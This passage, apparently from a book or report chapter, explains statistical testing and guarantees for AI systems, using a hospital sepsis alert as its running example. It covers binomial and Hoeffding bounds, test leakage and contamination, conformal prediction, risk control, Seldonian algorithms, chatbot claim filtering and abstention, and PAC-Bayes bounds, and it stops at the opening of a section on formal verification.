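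The two bounds are consistent. Hoeffding's bound also covers scores between 0 and 1, such as a partial mark for a late alert, and it allows for the widest spread such scores could have. That makes it looser than necessary for simple hits and misses, where the exact method never gives a higher limit. Hoeffding's formula is still useful for planning because it is easy to calculate with. For example, it shows that a margin of five points takes 600 cases.

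A good alert can also fail a small test. If the true miss rate is 15%, the alert has only about a 55% chance of passing a test on 200 cases, compared with about 94% on 600 cases. After a failed test, the hospital lacks evidence for the claim, but the alert may still be good. Collecting more cases takes a lot of work, though. If 2% of patients develop sepsis, the hospital has to follow about 10,000 patients to find 200 cases and 30,000 to find 600.

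### Domain, minimum performance, test

The statistical methods for such testing are old, but European lawmakers did not build the AI Act around them. In *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023) criticized the draft Act for requiring extensive documentation but setting no testable level of quality. They wanted every assessment to be based on a precise definition of the application domain, minimum performance requirements derived from the risks, and a statistical test on independent random samples from that domain.

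Their definition of the domain is stricter than a description of intended use. It has to explain how to obtain one random case at a time, clearly enough that independent engineers would understand it in the same way. For the sepsis alert, "adult ward patients" is too vague. The definition would have to name the hospitals, the period, the laboratory equipment and the rule for picking a stay. Without these details, "a random patient" has no clear meaning, and the binomial formula applies only to patients chosen at random.

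Someone still has to decide whether the described process matches the patients the alert will be used for. Wing (2024), a computer scientist at Columbia University, points out in her keynote slides, *Trustworthy AI*, that this can be circular, because specifying unseen data requires assumptions about them, and these may be the same assumptions that went into the model. She suggests starting with a specification small enough for people to check by inspection and then refining it. The circularity is less of a problem for a hospital that can sample its own patients than for a company that plans to sell to hospitals it has never visited.

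Nessler and colleagues also reject rules that require training data to be "representative". They argue that developers should be free to repeat rare cases, create artificial ones or leave some out, because only a test of the finished model shows whether it is accurate or fair. This reasoning is sound when test data are plentiful, but a hospital with 12 sepsis cases a year in some minority group cannot test a sepsis alert on that group with any confidence. Knowing that the developers trained the model on hardly any such patients would then be a useful warning.

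They concede that random sampling can measure how a chatbot responds to typical first prompts, but cannot predict what users will get out of the chatbot by rephrasing a request until they succeed.

### The TÜV Austria scheme

Doms worked for TÜV Austria, which inspects and certifies technical products, and the proposal became the core of the company's certification scheme for AI. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025) describes an audit catalogue that the company and Johannes Kepler University Linz have worked on since 2019. Besides functional requirements, the catalogue covers secure software development, ethics and data privacy.

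In their worked example, the auditors require a classifier to be correct more than 90% of the time, at a 5% significance level. It gets 94 of 100 test cases right and fails, because a classifier with a true accuracy of 90% would do at least that well 11.7% of the time. With 188 correct out of 200, the observed accuracy is still 94%, but that chance drops to 3.2% and the classifier passes.

The auditors also need to know how the developers drew the sample. Schweighofer and colleagues imagine a factory where 80% of the painted parts are blue and 20% are red. A scratch detector that gets every blue part right and every red part wrong scores 80% on a simple random sample and 50% on a sample with equal numbers of each colour. The same choice would change the results for the sepsis alert in the earlier example, which worked poorly for a minority group. It misses 19.5% of patients in a simple random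 sample, but 37.5% if the hospital tests equal numbers from both groups. Both figures are correct, but the first estimates the miss rate across all patients, while the second gives the two groups equal weight.

The mistakes that the auditors have found in practice are quite elementary. Some developers trained and tested a system on data from German-speaking countries but meant to use it across Europe. Others put frames from the same video into both the training and test data, or had too few test cases to draw a conclusion.

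A certificate under the scheme states that the system met TÜV Austria's own catalogue. According to Schweighofer and colleagues, the scheme is not accredited and does not count as the conformity assessment that the AI Act requires. The joint venture behind it advertised certification in a September 2026 press release carried by APA-OTS, *Vertrauenswürdige KI* (2026). The release mentioned numerous projects but did not give the number of certificates, and no study has yet compared certified systems with uncertified ones in use. Some of the people who argue that such tests should be mandatory also sell them, though that does not weaken the mathematics.

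### Rules for medical devices and aircraft

Medical device regulators also ask for separation, and they pay more attention to the sources of hidden connections. In 2021 the American, Canadian and British authorities published ten guiding principles for machine learning in medical devices. One is that training and test data should be independent, and it lists the patient, the site and the way staff acquired the data as possible links between them. Under that principle, testing a sepsis model on new patients from the hospital that supplied its training data needs at least some justification.

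The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has more detailed guidance on software that marks suspicious areas in medical images. It discourages makers from repeatedly using the same test cases. Makers who do should draw cases at random from a larger, growing collection and limit how often they use each one. They should also keep the cases away from developers, show developers only summary results, and log every access.

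The European Union Aviation Safety Agency said in a 2024 concept paper that applicants should keep test data independent of the data used in development, show that the data cover the operational design domain, and quantify how far performance could drop on new inputs. Aviation engineers also bring a habit of independent checking from conventional software, where someone other than the author must carry out many of the checks on the most critical functions.

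None of these documents is binding law, and none sets a general threshold for acceptable accuracy. TÜV Austria is the most explicit about the statistical test, and the FDA goes into the most depth on what happens when a company reuses its test data.

### Leakage

Leakage occurs when a model benefits during testing from information it will not have in use. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) sorts leakage into eight types in three groups.

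In the simplest group, developers fail to separate training and test data properly. They may have no test set, or have duplicates in both sets. They may also split the data too late. If a team first fills in missing blood results with averages over all the patients, or picks the most informative measurements using data from all of them, the test patients' data has already influenced the model.

Another group of errors comes from inputs that the model should not have. In one study, a model predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients took drugs for it. The sepsis alert would have the same fault if it used antibiotic orders, which doctors often write because they already suspect an infection. Testing the alert on new patients would not fix this, because their stored records also contain the orders. The hospital has to give the alert each record as it stood at the moment of prediction.

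In the remaining types, the test cases differ from the cases the claim is about. A study may train on later patients and test on earlier ones, put images of the same patient in both the training and test sets, or drop difficult cases. Schweighofer and colleagues describe a well-known model for detecting pneumonia. Its makers split 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients by image, so the model could recognise patients from its training data. Its performance fell when they split the data by patient.

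Kapoor and Narayanan collected 22 reviews by other researchers, from 17 scientific fields, that had found leakage in 294 papers. By May 2024, their running list on Princeton University's page *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* had reached 648 papers in 30 fields. They call this "a vast underestimate" in *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, and they are probably right, because most reviewers read only the papers and never opened the code. But the list does not show how common leakage is in science as a whole, since it was compiled from reviews that had found problems.

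Leakage inflates some results more than others. Kapoor and Narayanan checked political science papers in which complex models seemed to predict civil wars far better than logistic regression, a decades-old method. After they corrected the errors, the advantage disappeared. They propose that researchers answer 21 questions about their data and justify each answer, an easy check that a hospital could also demand from a vendor.

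### Using one test set many times

Even a test set kept fully separate from the training data becomes less reliable with repeated use. Suppose the developers try 20 candidate models on the same 200 sepsis patients and submit the best, which missed 30. A single model with a true miss rate of 20% has a 4.3% chance of missing 30 or fewer. If all 20 models had that miss rate and their results were independent, the chance that at least one would miss 30 or fewer is 1 − 0.957^20, or about 58%. Models tested on the same patients usually get similar results, which lowers the figure, but the hospital can't know by how much.

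The standard remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 5% risk of error equally among the candidates. With 20 candidates, each has to pass at 0.25%.

| Upper limit after 30 misses in 200 cases | One model | Best of 20 models |
|---|---|---|
| Exact binomial | 19.8% | 23.3% |
| Hoeffding | 23.7% | 27.2% |

The claim now fails under either method. The best model could miss no more than 24 cases and still pass. The team can avoid the penalty by using tuning data to choose among the 20 models and then testing only the one it chose.

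The correction assumes that the team fixed all its candidates before seeing any results. In that case, according to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), the error grows slowly, with √(log *k* / *n*) for *k* models and *n* test cases. It grows far faster if each result influences the next model, and the guarantee becomes worthless once *k* reaches *n*. For example, a team could submit random lists of alarms, keep the lists that beat chance on the test patients, and combine them by majority vote. The combination would score well on those patients but be useless for any others.

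Dwork and colleagues found a way to make such reuse safe by limiting what the developers learn. In their "reusable holdout", the developers never see the test data and send each query to an algorithm. If a model performs about as well on the test data as on the training data, the algorithm confirms only that. If the results differ, it returns the test result with random noise added. The number of queries it can answer grows exponentially with the size of the test set, as long as the developers do not overfit too often. With only 200 cases, though, the noise would probably make the answers too imprecise to be much use.

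A hospital can apply the same principle without an algorithm by telling the developers only "pass" or "fail", allowing five attempts, and stopping at the first pass. Before each new attempt, the developers know only that the earlier ones failed, so they could have planned all five in advance. The Bonferroni correction therefore works, and each version has to pass at the 1% level, which allows 26 misses.

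### Reuse in practice

Experiments have found much less damage than the theory permits. The best-known is a re-test of ImageNet, a collection of photographs on which researchers had compared image classifiers for years. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Benjamin Recht and three colleagues collected new test photographs by the original procedure. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but models that had done better on the old photographs also did better on the new ones. If researchers had merely been fitting the old test set, the newest models should have lost the most accuracy, and they did not. The drop came largely from a slight difference between the new photographs and the old, a form of distribution shift. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) cites a study that also found no significant overfitting in classification competitions on the website Kaggle.

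One explanation, from *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019), is that models built for the same benchmark make similar predictions, so hundreds of entries amount to far fewer separate attempts. Another, from *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019), is that overfitting is harder when there are many possible answers. ImageNet's main contest has 1,000 classes, while a sepsis alert has only two and so gets little of that protection.

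Fregonara and colleagues trained 36,000 models on five benchmarks and compared the settings that scored best on tuning data with those that scored best on the test data itself. On one image benchmark, the two methods gave equally good results in 48% of runs, nearly always because they picked the same settings. Tuning on test data did inflate scores, but in 20 of 24 comparisons the inflation was smaller than the variation between repeated runs, and rankings barely changed. The researchers conclude that others should feel free to tune on test data if they disclose it.

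That is reasonable advice for ranking methods, since they all get the same small advantage, but it does not apply to a safety claim with a fixed limit. The sepsis alert passed with 30 misses and would have failed with 31, so even a slight inflation could decide the outcome. Variation between runs can raise or lower the score, and the bounds already allow for chance in the sample, but tuning on the test data always makes the model look better than it is. The ImageNet models kept their ranking, but that would not help a hospital if the alert it bought was still the best on the market but had a miss rate 12 points higher than the maker had claimed.

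### When the test is in the training data

Developers train large language models on so much public text and code that the training data may include a test's questions and answers, even if nobody intended it. This problem is called contamination.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from 12 public software projects. A model gets a description of a fault and has to change the code so that hidden tests pass. OpenAI published the set in 2024, after three experts reviewed each problem. For a time, companies routinely quoted scores on it when they released a model. OpenAI abandoned it in February 2026 and gave two reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

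One was that many tests were faulty. OpenAI had at least six engineers examine each of the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. The engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of these problems. Some tests rejected correct solutions for not using, for example, a function name that the description never mentioned. Others checked for features that nobody had asked for. The percentage does not apply to the whole set, because OpenAI picked problems that were hard for o3. But even if the other 362 problems had no flaws, about 16% of the set would be flawed, which is more than the earlier estimate of 5 to 10% on Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page.

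The other reason was contamination. OpenAI had one model question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem. Each of the three could reproduce the original programmer's fix or exact wording from the task for some problems. In one case Google's model could do this given only the problem's identification number. The questioning model had access to the answers and might have given hints, so OpenAI had another model check the strongest cases for hints and then reviewed those cases by hand.

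The audit shows that the models had been trained on some of the problems, but not how many points this added to their scores. Bad tests lower a model's score and memorised answers raise it, so a score of 80% could be too low or too high. Contamination can also hide bad tests, since a model that has memorised the required function name will pass a test that a capable programmer would fail.

OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, in which it had found less contamination. It withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after a further audit led it to estimate that about 30% of those tasks were also broken. The best pass rate on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A test set can be new, hard and largely uncontaminated and still measure the wrong thing, which is again the problem of construct validity.

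### Sealed test sets and their costs

Nessler and colleagues want testers to draw a new sample after the model is final. They consider a secret test set insufficient for certification if it stays the same, because nobody could rule out that information about it had reached the developers.

Producing fresh test data takes a lot of work. OpenAI favours tasks that experts write privately and graders assess by hand, and calls this approach "resource-intensive". For the sepsis alert, doctors would have to read charts to determine who had sepsis, and every new version of the alert would have to be tested on new patients or have its results corrected for reusing the old ones.

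Secrecy also makes a test harder to check. Engineers found the faults in SWE-bench Verified because they could read the problems and the tests. If a company's model fails a secret test, the company has to trust the tester's claim that the questions were fair. An independent panel that reviews the questions confidentially would help, though each additional reader could leak them. If a model runs only on its developer's servers, the tester has to send the questions there, and the developer can keep them after the first run unless a contract or technical barrier prevents it.

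Withholding test answers can even encourage researchers to report results on data they also used for tuning, which it is supposed to prevent. Fregonara and colleagues document that many researchers did this with the open data after the organisers of ImageNet and of GLUE, a set of language tasks, withheld the official test answers, and that the code of several well-known models labels those open data the "test" set.

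Unlike the makers of benchmarks, a hospital can test on future patients, whose records cannot have leaked to anyone. It can run the finished alert without showing the results to staff and have doctors review the charts later. If it admits 1,000 eligible patients a month and 2% develop sepsis, it will take ten months to collect the 200 cases it needs. During that time no patient benefits from the alert, and the vendor will probably release a new version before the test is over.

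## Statistical guarantees for a model that is already trained

So far the hospital has tested an alert whose threshold someone else had fixed. It can also use patient data to set the threshold. The hospital computes the trained model's risk scores for a sample of patients whose records were not used in training, and puts the threshold where the miss rate should stay within 20%. This threshold comes with its own guarantee, and the hospital doesn't have to retrain the model or look inside it.

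### A threshold found by counting

The best-known method of this kind is conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and others developed from the late 1990s. Its most common version, split conformal prediction, uses calibration data that are separate from the training data.

Suppose the hospital has 200 calibration cases, all ward patients who developed sepsis. For each, it records the highest risk score the model gave before a doctor ordered treatment. It sorts the 200 scores from lowest to highest and sets the threshold at the 40th. From then on, the alert fires for any patient whose score reaches the threshold.

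Now another patient develops sepsis. If she comes from the same population as the other 200, the 201 patients are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. Her score is therefore equally likely to have any rank among the 201. The alert misses her only if her score is below the threshold, which would put it among the 40 lowest of the 201. The chance of a miss is 40/201, or 19.9%, and tied scores can only make it smaller.

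By the same argument, with *n* calibration cases and a limit of α, the threshold is the *k*-th lowest score, where *k* is α(*n* + 1) rounded down. The 41st score would have given the hospital 41/201, or 20.4%, just over the limit. For a limit of 1%, the hospital would need at least 99 cases. With fewer, *k* is zero, and the alert has to fire for everyone.

This argument does not depend on how the model works or how its scores are distributed. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes the method as needing no assumptions about the model and minimal ones about the data. The guarantee still depends on exchangeability, which new laboratory equipment or a different mix of patients can break.

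The same counting gives an error margin for a model that predicts a number. If a model predicts how many days patients will stay, the hospital can compare its predictions with the actual stays of 200 patients and sort the errors by size. If the 181st smallest error is four days, the next patient's actual stay will be within four days of the prediction with a probability of at least 181/201, or 90%. For a model that labels photographs, the method returns a set of possible labels. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) shows one picture of a fox squirrel that gets a single label and harder pictures of the same animal that get several.

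### A guarantee that a useless model can satisfy

Even if the model's risk scores were random numbers, setting the alert threshold at the 40th lowest score among the sepsis patients would still give a miss probability of at most 40/201, because the proof does not assume that the scores predict sepsis. But random scores have the same distribution in patients with and without sepsis, so the alert would fire for about 80% of all patients. On a ward with 1,000 eligible patients a month, 20 of whom develop sepsis, it would catch about 16 of the 20 and raise about 785 false alarms.

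More generally, Angelopoulos and Bates point out that the guarantee of conformal prediction always holds, but that the quality of the scores determines whether the results are useful. A vendor's conformal guarantee on the miss rate therefore gives a hospital no information about the quality of the model unless the vendor also reports the false alarms at the same threshold.

### The sample actually drawn

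The figure of 40/201 is an average over all the samples of 200 patients that the hospital might have drawn. But the hospital draws only one sample and uses the resulting threshold for years. If that sample happens to contain many easy cases, the threshold will be too high that whole time.

Vovk worked out how much the result varies from sample to sample, and Angelopoulos and Bates give his formula. For the alert, the true miss rate follows a Beta distribution with parameters 40 and 161. In nine out of ten samples it lies between about 15% and 25%. If the hospital has promised its patients a miss rate of at most 20%, the conformal threshold will exceed that limit in about 47% of samples. Larger samples narrow the range. With 1,000 cases and a limit of 10%, Angelopoulos and Bates find that the error rate is usually between 8% and 12%.

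*Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) gives a guarantee for the specific sample the user has. The user chooses a limit α and an error probability δ, and the procedure finds a threshold whose true error rate is at most α with probability at least 1 − δ. For the alert, this means an error rate of at most 20% with 95% confidence, which has the same form as the claim the hospital tested before.

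The procedure starts with a threshold so low that the alert misses nobody, then raises it step by step. At each step, it computes an upper limit on the true miss rate from the observed misses, and it stops before that limit reaches 20%. With the exact binomial bound from the previous section, the procedure allows 30 misses in 200 cases, so the threshold is the 31st lowest score.

Even if the hospital looked at 31 thresholds, it does not need the kind of correction it made when it compared 20 models. Raising the threshold can only increase the true miss rate, so that rate passes 20% at a single point. The procedure goes wrong only if the upper limit is too low at that point, and the chance of this is at most 5%.

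| Rule for 200 cases and a 20% limit | Misses among the 200 | Average true miss rate | Chance that the true miss rate is above 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal prediction | 39 | 19.9% | about 47% |
| Risk control, exact binomial bound | 30 | 15.4% | 4.3% |
| Risk control, Hoeffding's bound | 22 | 11.4% | under 0.1% |

The extra confidence requires a lower threshold, which causes more false alarms because it also flags more patients who do not have sepsis. The last row shows that the looser Hoeffding bound would make the alert far more cautious than the hospital asked for.

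The method of Bates and colleagues also covers errors of different severity. In their brain scan example, missing a stroke counts as a loss of 100 and missing a normal result as a loss of 0.1. A hospital could count a late alert as half a miss, because lowering the threshold never makes an alert later. For such graded losses, they recommend a bound that accounts for the observed variance.

### Testing thresholds in a fixed order

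Some error rates do not consistently rise or fall as the threshold increases. Suppose the alert raises 100 alarms, of which 80 are false. A slightly higher threshold removes six false alarms and four correct ones. Now 74 of 90 alarms are false, so the false share has risen from 80% to 82%. A hospital that wants to limit this share therefore cannot assume that it crosses the limit at only one threshold.

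Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, deal with this by testing, for each threshold, the hypothesis that its error rate is above the limit. They compute how unlikely the calibration results would be if that were true, and the user approves the threshold only if the results would be unlikely enough. With 20 thresholds, the Bonferroni correction again allows only 24 misses.

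Testing the thresholds in a fixed order avoids most of this loss. The hospital lists the thresholds before it looks at the calibration data, usually starting with the one most likely to pass. It tests them in that order, each at the full 5%, and stops at the first failure. It can approve a threshold that really breaks the limit only if it approves the first such threshold on the list, and the chance of that is at most 5%. The limit of 30 misses therefore still applies, even with 20 thresholds on the list.

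The hospital can choose the order from experience or from tuning data, but not from the calibration data. A poor order can make the result less useful but no less safe. If the hospital starts with a threshold that is too high, the first test fails and the procedure approves nothing, even if a lower threshold would have passed. Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore also allow several starting points, with the 5% divided among them. The hospital may use any approved threshold, even if it chooses by comparing false alarms on the calibration data.

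The method can enforce several limits together. The hospital could require that the alert miss at most 20% of sepsis cases and that at most 85% of alarms be false, and approve a threshold only if it passes both tests. A threshold that breaks either limit has at most a 5% chance of passing the test for that limit. The limit on false alarms should also rule out the useless model. If scores are random and 2% of patients develop sepsis, about 98% of alarms are false at any threshold, so the procedure would almost certainly approve none.

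### Seldonian algorithms

All these methods leave the training to somebody else. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, put the check inside the learning algorithm. They call such an algorithm Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The user defines undesirable behaviour through a function *g* that is positive whenever a model misbehaves, and chooses a permitted error probability δ. The algorithm must then satisfy

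Pr( *g*(*a*(*D*)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ

where *D* is the data and *a*(*D*) is the model that the algorithm returns. For the sepsis alert, *g* would be the true miss rate minus 20%, and δ would be 5%.

The algorithm first splits the data into two parts. In a step called candidate selection, it uses the first part to train and choose one model. The form of the test that follows is set in advance, so the algorithm can select a model that performs well and seems likely to pass. For the alert, it might choose a model with a miss rate of 14% over one with a miss rate of 18% and fewer false alarms.

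The safety test then uses the second part to compute an upper limit on *g*, for example with Hoeffding's inequality. If the limit is zero or less, the algorithm returns the model; otherwise it returns "no solution found". Only one model is tested on the second part, so the limit needs no correction for multiple testing. But a team would lose the guarantee if it reshuffled its data after each "no solution found" until a model passed, just as it would if it kept reusing a test set.

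The 5% is the chance that a run of the algorithm returns a bad model, which is different from the share of returned models that are bad. If no model could meet the limit with the available measurements, the algorithm could still return a model in up to 5% of runs, and every one of those models would break the limit. This also applies to the other 95% guarantees in this section.

Thomas and colleagues tried the approach on data from 43,303 students in Brazil, predicting their grades in the first three semesters of university from nine entrance exams. Three standard methods, including a neural network, predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women on average. The Seldonian versions kept the average errors for men and women within 0.05 grade points of each other, with a probability of about 95%.

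In another experiment, the algorithms predicted whether a student's average would be above 3.0. The experiment used five definitions of fairness and 250 trials. Two existing fairness methods each violated at least one definition. Only the Seldonian algorithms reliably enforced all five. They lost little accuracy, but often returned no solution when given small amounts of data.

The third experiment concerned insulin doses for a simulated person with type 1 diabetes. A standard algorithm often proposed doses that made low blood sugar more common, although its objective penalised low blood sugar. In 200 trials the Seldonian algorithm never did so, and it found better doses than the original ones after one to five months of data.

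These results show that the approach can work, but they are weaker evidence of how it would perform in a clinic, because the patient was a computer model. Thomas and colleagues describe the experiments as proof of principle. Some of their algorithms are only "quasi-Seldonian", since they rely on approximations such as the central limit theorem, which is not exact for a finite sample. The framework also cannot prevent harm that no user thought to define. Its most useful feature for a buyer may be that the algorithm can return no model, whereas standard training always returns one, however little evidence there is that it is safe.

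### The average patient and the individual patient

All these guarantees are averages over patients. A conformal guarantee of 20% would still allow the alert to miss 60% of a minority group, as in the earlier result. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) imagine a doctor whose predictions are right for 95% of patients but never for anyone under 25. They point out that patients would hope for information that is accurate for their own circumstances.

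A marginal guarantee holds on average over all patients, while a conditional guarantee holds for each kind of patient. The sepsis alert cannot realistically offer a fully conditional guarantee. Once the hospital has fixed the threshold, the alert always gives the same result for the same record, so it misses either all or none of the sepsis patients with that exact record. To guarantee a miss rate of at most 20% for every possible record, the alert would have to fire for every record that a patient with sepsis might have.

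Barber and colleagues describe a more general result, which Vovk and others had proved. If a method gives a conditional guarantee for predicted numbers without any assumptions about the data, its ranges must have infinite average length for nearly every patient. No finite sample can rule out that patients with one exact combination of age, blood pressure and laboratory results respond very differently from patients who are almost the same. Statisticians can avoid this problem by assuming that similar patients have similar outcomes, but then the guarantee depends on that assumption.

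Barber and colleagues then considered a weaker guarantee, one that covers every group that makes up at least 10% of patients, however the group is defined. One way to achieve it is to make the overall error rate so low that a group would stay within its limit even if it suffered every error. For example, if the overall error rate is 0.5%, a group of 10% that suffered every error would have a rate of 5%. They proved that no method can do essentially better than this. For the alert, a 20% limit for every such group would require an overall limit of 2%, and the threshold would drop from the 40th lowest score to the 4th.

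The hospital can do much better if it names the groups it cares about and calibrates a separate threshold for each, provided there are enough cases. With 12 sepsis cases from a minority group, conformal prediction puts the threshold at the second lowest score and gives an average miss probability of 2/13, or 15%. The 95% version is impossible with 12 cases, because an alert with a true miss rate of 20% would still catch all 12 about 7% of the time. Reaching 95% confidence takes 14 cases with no misses.

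### Removing doubtful claims from a chatbot's answers

A language model's answer can be partly right, so researchers have had to decide what counts as an error. In 2024, Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto proposed a method called conformal factuality. It splits an answer into separate claims, scores how likely each is to be true, and deletes those that score below a threshold. To set the threshold, researchers first find the lowest value for each calibration question at which every remaining claim is true. The conformal rule then picks one of these values. With a target of 95%, the filtered answer to a new question should have at least a 95% chance of containing no false claims.

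*Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026) applied this to systems that search for documents several times, each search building on the last, before they write an answer. Rehman and Yeh tested two small language models on three sets of 60 questions. They averaged the results over 100 random splits of each set into 30 questions for calibration and 30 for testing. Without filtering, the documents supported every claim in 56% to 76% of answers. With filtering at the 95% target, this rose to between 95.8% and 97.2%.

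The filter kept only 4% to 31% of the claims, and only 10% to 51% of answers had anything left in them. An empty answer counts as a success because it contains no false claims, so the headline figures understate how often the answers users see contain unsupported claims. Between 2.8% and 4.2% of all answers still contained an unsupported claim, and none of those answers can have been empty. In the setting where only 9.7% of answers were not empty, between 29% and 43% of the answers a user would see must therefore have contained an unsupported claim.

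The small calibration set made the losses worse. With 30 questions and a 5% limit, the conformal rule must use the strictest threshold required by any of the questions, so a single false claim with a high score can leave most of the other answers empty. The results also depend on the labels. In each experiment, the model that wrote the answers also judged whether the documents supported them, and it may well have missed its own mistakes.

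Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, found the same loss of content with other models, on biographies, mathematics problems and search questions. They also tested the filter on data that did not match the calibration data. When they calibrated it on claims written by GPT-4 and used it on another model's answers, the share of fully correct answers could fall below the target, most clearly in mathematics. The share dropped sharply when they replaced some of the true claims in the answers with plausible false ones. Adding enough false claims to the calibration data restored the guarantee but left many more answers empty.

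More encouragingly, they also found that small models trained to check whether a text supports a statement scored the claims at least as well as large language models did, with less than a hundredth of the computation. This helps because better scores are the only way to keep more content at the same level of reliability.

Deleting claims one at a time causes a further problem when the claims depend on each other. If the filter removes the second step of a mathematical argument, the third may no longer follow. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) describes an alternative called coherent factuality, which maps the dependencies between claims and requires the remaining text to be logically coherent. It assumes that someone knows the true dependencies, which may not be so in practice.

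The conformal factuality guarantee also holds only on average, so a filter may meet its target over all questions but do badly on medical ones. According to *Conformal Policy Control* (2026), John Cherian and colleagues extended the method in 2024 so that the guarantee holds for subgroups of prompts as well. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) replaces the single threshold with one that depends on features of the question, and reports better reliability within subgroups.

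### Refusing to answer

A chatbot can also give whole answers and refuse the questions it is unsure about. What matters to users is then the error rate among the answers it gives. Many confidence scores rank right answers above wrong ones well, but *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that good ranking does not by itself certify that error rate. Researchers have adapted both kinds of guarantee to this task. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) describes COIN, which uses upper confidence bounds to control the error rate with high probability, and LEC, which controls it on average and is less conservative.

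However good the scores, a minimum number of refusals is unavoidable. Suppose a model is wrong on a share μ of all questions and the limit is α. In the best case, every refused question is one that it would have got wrong. If it refuses a share *r*, the errors cannot exceed *r* plus α times the remaining 1 − *r*. Solving for *r* gives

refusals ≥ (μ − α) / (1 − α)

*Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) credits this formula to Kotte. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) derives a slightly more general version and applies it to finding names of people, places and organisations in news text. With a 10% limit, a 72-billion-parameter model with a 24% error rate has to refuse at least 15.6% of the time, and a 3-billion-parameter model with a 42% error rate has to refuse at least 35.6%. Actual refusal rates are higher because real scores do not rank errors perfectly.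 A buyer can make this calculation before paying for any calibration data.

A model can also go wrong by answering a question that has no answer. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) sets one limit on the rate of such errors and another on the rate of wrong answers to answerable questions. Its procedure chooses two thresholds on tuning data, freezes them, and checks both error rates on separate data with exact binomial bounds, so that both limits hold together with 90% confidence. A score for whether a question was answerable did little to prevent wrong answers. When the models relied on that score alone, the upper bounds on the wrong-answer rate were 56% and 61% for models with 2 to 3 billion parameters and between 31% and 47% for models with 7 to 14 billion. The smallest models therefore failed to meet even a 50% limit, which is far too lax for anything that affects safety.

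A developer can also calibrate the prompt, the instructions placed before every question. In Prompt Risk Control (Zollo et al., 2024), the developer writes several candidate prompts, computes an upper bound on the risk of each from calibration data, and uses only those whose bound is below the limit. Each extra candidate requires some statistical correction, as each extra threshold does when thresholds are not tested in a fixed order.

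### Guarantees from the training data

All the methods so far need cases that were not used in training. PAC-Bayes bounds, which David McAllester introduced in the late 1990s, give a guarantee based on the training data itself. The name combines "probably approximately correct", a term from learning theory, with Bayesian statistics.

Before seeing any data, the developers choose a probability distribution over all the models they might end up with, called the prior. Training produces a second distribution, the posterior, and the system draws a model at random from it whenever it makes a prediction. With *n* independent training cases, one common form of the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

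true error ≤ training error + √( (KL + ln(2√*n*/δ)) / 2*n* )

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far training has moved the posterior from the prior. A larger KL weakens the bound, to account for using the same cases to train the model and to calculate the bound. A model that has memorised thousands of patients needs a very specific posterior, so its KL is large and the bound is weak. The bound holds for every posterior at the same time, so developers can search for a good one as long as they like without invalidating the bound.

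Suppose the developers trained the alert on 5,000 sepsis cases and it missed 10% of them. If training had not moved the distribution at all, the true miss rate would be at most 12.8% with 95% confidence. With a KL of 500, the limit is 32.5%, so the hospital could not accept the claim of 20%. That claim would require a KL below about 92, which is very little for a neural network with millions of adjustable numbers.

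For a long time, the bounds on neural networks' error rates were above 100%, so they guaranteed nothing. In 2017, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy obtained a meaningful bound by training a network to make the bound small. On a simplified task with handwritten digits, they guaranteed an error rate of at most about 16%, while the measured rate on test data was about 3%. In 2021, María Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues obtained bounds much closer to the measured error. Part of their improvement came from using some of the data to choose the prior and computing the bound on the rest, which again requires splitting the data.

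The training cases also have to be a random sample from the population in which people will use the system. Developers can no longer apply the bound in this form if they repeat rare cases or add artificial ones, which Nessler and colleagues want them to be free to do. A hospital cannot compute the bound from the alert's results alone, because the calculation also requires the prior and the details of the training. The bound divides KL by the number of cases, so it is weakest for vendors with very few cases, who may be tempted to use all of them for training and still claim a guarantee.

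## Mathematical proof about a trained model

All the guarantees so far allow some errors, and we can't tell from them which patients the errors affect. Formal verification aims for a stricter guarantee, a mathematical proof that a trained network has a certain property for every input in a defined set. A program called a verifier takes the network with its parameters fixed, a description of the set of inputs, and the property. Within a time limit, it returns one of three answers. "Proved" means that no input in the set breaks the property. "Refuted" means that the verifier found an input that does, called a counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network on it. "Unknown" means that the verifier ran out of time or that its method was too imprecise to decide.

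The makers of the sepsis alert could try to prove that an increase in lactate, a blood value that rises in severe sepsis, never lowers the risk score when all other measurements stay the same. A proof would cover every combination of measurements within the stated ranges, including those of patients unlike any in the records, so it would not depend on exchangeability.

### A small proof

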